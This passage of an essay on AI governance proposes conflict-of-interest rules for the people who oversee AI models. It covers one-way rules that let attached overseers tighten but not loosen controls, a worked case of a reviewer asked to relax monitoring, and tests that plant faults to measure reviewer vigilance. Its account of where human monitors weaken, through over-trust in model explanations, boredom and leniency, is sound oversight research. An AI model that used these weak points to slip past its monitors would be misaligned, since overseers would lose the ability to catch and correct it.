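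At OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who approve releases are already mostly not the people who run the tests. A company would have to extend this separation to smaller decisions, such as closing an incident. It would also have to keep slanted reports from misleading the people who decide, perhaps by having them read a few randomly chosen transcripts themselves.

Professional investment may be the easiest tie to write into a rule. According to European Commission guidance, a notified body's staff may not assess a device they helped design or make, however long ago that was. They must also generally wait three years before assessing a former employer's products. Both rules depend only on a person's work history. An AI company could copy the first by barring whoever designed a safeguard from deciding whether to weaken it. The three-year wait would be harder to copy because it would exclude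 many of the best-qualified evaluators.

### Tightening but not loosening

Under a one-way rule, an overseer with a declared tie could still pause a system, narrow its permissions or increase its monitoring. Only someone without such a tie could resume the system, widen its permissions or reduce its monitoring.

Attachment usually makes people lenient, so an overseer who likes a model and still wants to restrict it has probably seen something serious. Her support for loosening restrictions is weaker evidence that loosening is warranted. A mistaken restriction is also easier to undo, because engineers can restore a permission that an overseer removed unnecessarily, but nobody can recall data that a model has leaked.

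The rule has two practical advantages over full recusal. The person who knows the system best can stop it at three in the morning without first finding an unattached colleague. The rule also makes it harder to silence critics. A manager would gain little by declaring a troublesome overseer too attached, because the overseer could still impose the restrictions the manager wanted to avoid.

An attached overseer can favour a system by doing nothing, for example by failing to tighten its controls or deciding that an incident needs no further action. To close this loophole, the rule needs a broad definition of loosening. A company could include any decision that lets the system do something it couldn't do before or act with less scrutiny. Closing an incident would then count, since scrutiny ends. So would letting a temporary restriction expire. Delaying a planned retirement would also count, because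 the system would run for longer than planned.

Some changes loosen oversight in one respect and tighten it in another. A new monitor might raise fewer alarms overall but catch more of the dangerous actions, and an attached overseer may be right that it is an improvement. Under the one-way rule she could propose it but not approve it, so a good change might be delayed for weeks while someone else learns enough to understand it.

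Restrictions could also pile up if the overseer can add them but only a busy colleague can remove them, and engineers may then start looking for ways around them. The overseer might also hesitate to add a restriction that she couldn't remove if she turned out to be wrong. One answer is to have someone who isn't attached to the system review each new restriction within, say, two weeks. The restriction would stay in force until the review. The review would also catch restrictions an overseer imposed because of a grudge.

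### The eighteen-month reviewer's request

To deal with the engineers' request for looser monitoring, the eighteen-month reviewer's company could combine the designs as follows:

1. She declares the facts. A short form asks how long she has worked with the model, whether she helped design the monitoring, how many of its alarms she has cleared, and whether she owns shares. It doesn't ask whether she likes the model, since she might not answer honestly.
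2. An ethics officer outside the product teams compares the form with a published list of ties. Designing the safeguard in question is on the list, so the reviewer loses her vote on this request.
3. The officer draws a replacement by lot from qualified reviewers who have never worked on this monitoring. Neither her manager nor the engineers choose. Almost everyone in the pool may own shares, so for a larger decision the officer would look outside the company.
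4. The replacement takes 200 random alarms that she cleared and traces each action through the records, without seeing her verdicts or the model's explanations. He then writes down a provisional view.
5. She gives evidence. She explains in writing, without the model's help, which alarms she thinks are harmless and what worries her about the change, and he questions her.
6. He decides and records his reasons. He could refuse, agree, or loosen the monitoring only for one well-understood kind of action, for a trial period of 60 days.
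7. She stays in her post until her term ends and keeps clearing alarms, while someone rechecks a random fifth of her decisions. She can restore the full monitoring at any time on her own authority, but can't loosen it again.

If each alarm took fifteen minutes to trace, the fourth step would take 50 hours, or a little over a working week. That is not much time when the engineers say they lose hours every day. But the replacement shouldn't conclude too much if none of the 200 alarms turns out to be dangerous. Statisticians' "rule of three" would still give an upper limit of about 3/200, or 1.5%, for the share of dangerous alarms among all those she cleared. With 1,000 alarms a month, as many as 15 could still be dangerous, which is a good reason to start with a trial on one kind of action.

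Choosing a replacement by lottery also requires more than one candidate. If only one other person at the company understands the monitoring, that person is probably the reviewer's closest colleague. The company could bring in someone from another model's team, but the engineers would have to wait a few weeks while that person learned the monitoring.

If the reviewer had wanted to tighten the monitoring instead, she could have done it that afternoon. The only further step would have been a colleague's review within two weeks.

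### How could a company test its rule?

A company could start by planting known faults, such as recordings of past misbehaviour, to see whether long-serving reviewers catch fewer of them than new ones. Reviewers would know that some faults are planted but not which ones, much as Gujarat's auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not the date. Someone would have to reveal each planted fault quickly, so that nobody shut down a working system because of a drill.

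The company would need more faults than it might expect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faults that the two groups catch. If new reviewers catch 90% and long-serving ones 70%, about 60 faults per group are enough. If the figures are 80% and 70%, the company needs about 290 per group.

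The formula counts every fault as independent evidence, so it overstates the strength of the evidence when a few people review them all. With three reviewers in each group, a difference between the groups might show only that one reviewer is unusually good. The company could reduce this problem by testing the same people in their first month and again after six, twelve and eighteen months, using new faults of similar difficulty.

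The test could also help show why reviewers miss faults. The company could include the model's explanation with a random half of the planted faults. If long-serving reviewers do worse only when they see an explanation, they have probably come to trust the model too much, and hiding the explanation until they have formed a view might be enough. If they do worse either way, boredom is the more likely cause, and a checklist or a change of work might help.

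Planted faults reveal little about whether a reviewer would report something embarrassing. To test that, the company could compare her real decisions with independent rechecks, as was done with auditors in Gujarat. Honest mistakes should include both harsh and lenient decisions, but the Gujarat auditors' errors heavily favoured the result their clients wanted. If reviewers' errors lean further towards leniency the longer they stay, their independence is probably declining, though the company would need to check that the recheckers weren't too strict.

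The company could test the rule by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its teams, and in the rest a year later. It would compare the two halves on missed faults, overly lenient judgments, how long engineers waited for decisions, and how many experienced reviewers resigned. Even a large AI company may have only a dozen suitable teams, so several companies might have to pool their results.

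The company should decide before the trial what result would make it change the rule. For example, if second-year reviewers catch as many planted faults as newcomers and are no more lenient on rechecks, the term limit would be making the company lose expertise for no visible benefit. The company could then drop the limit but keep the rechecks, which would show if reviewers later became more lenient.
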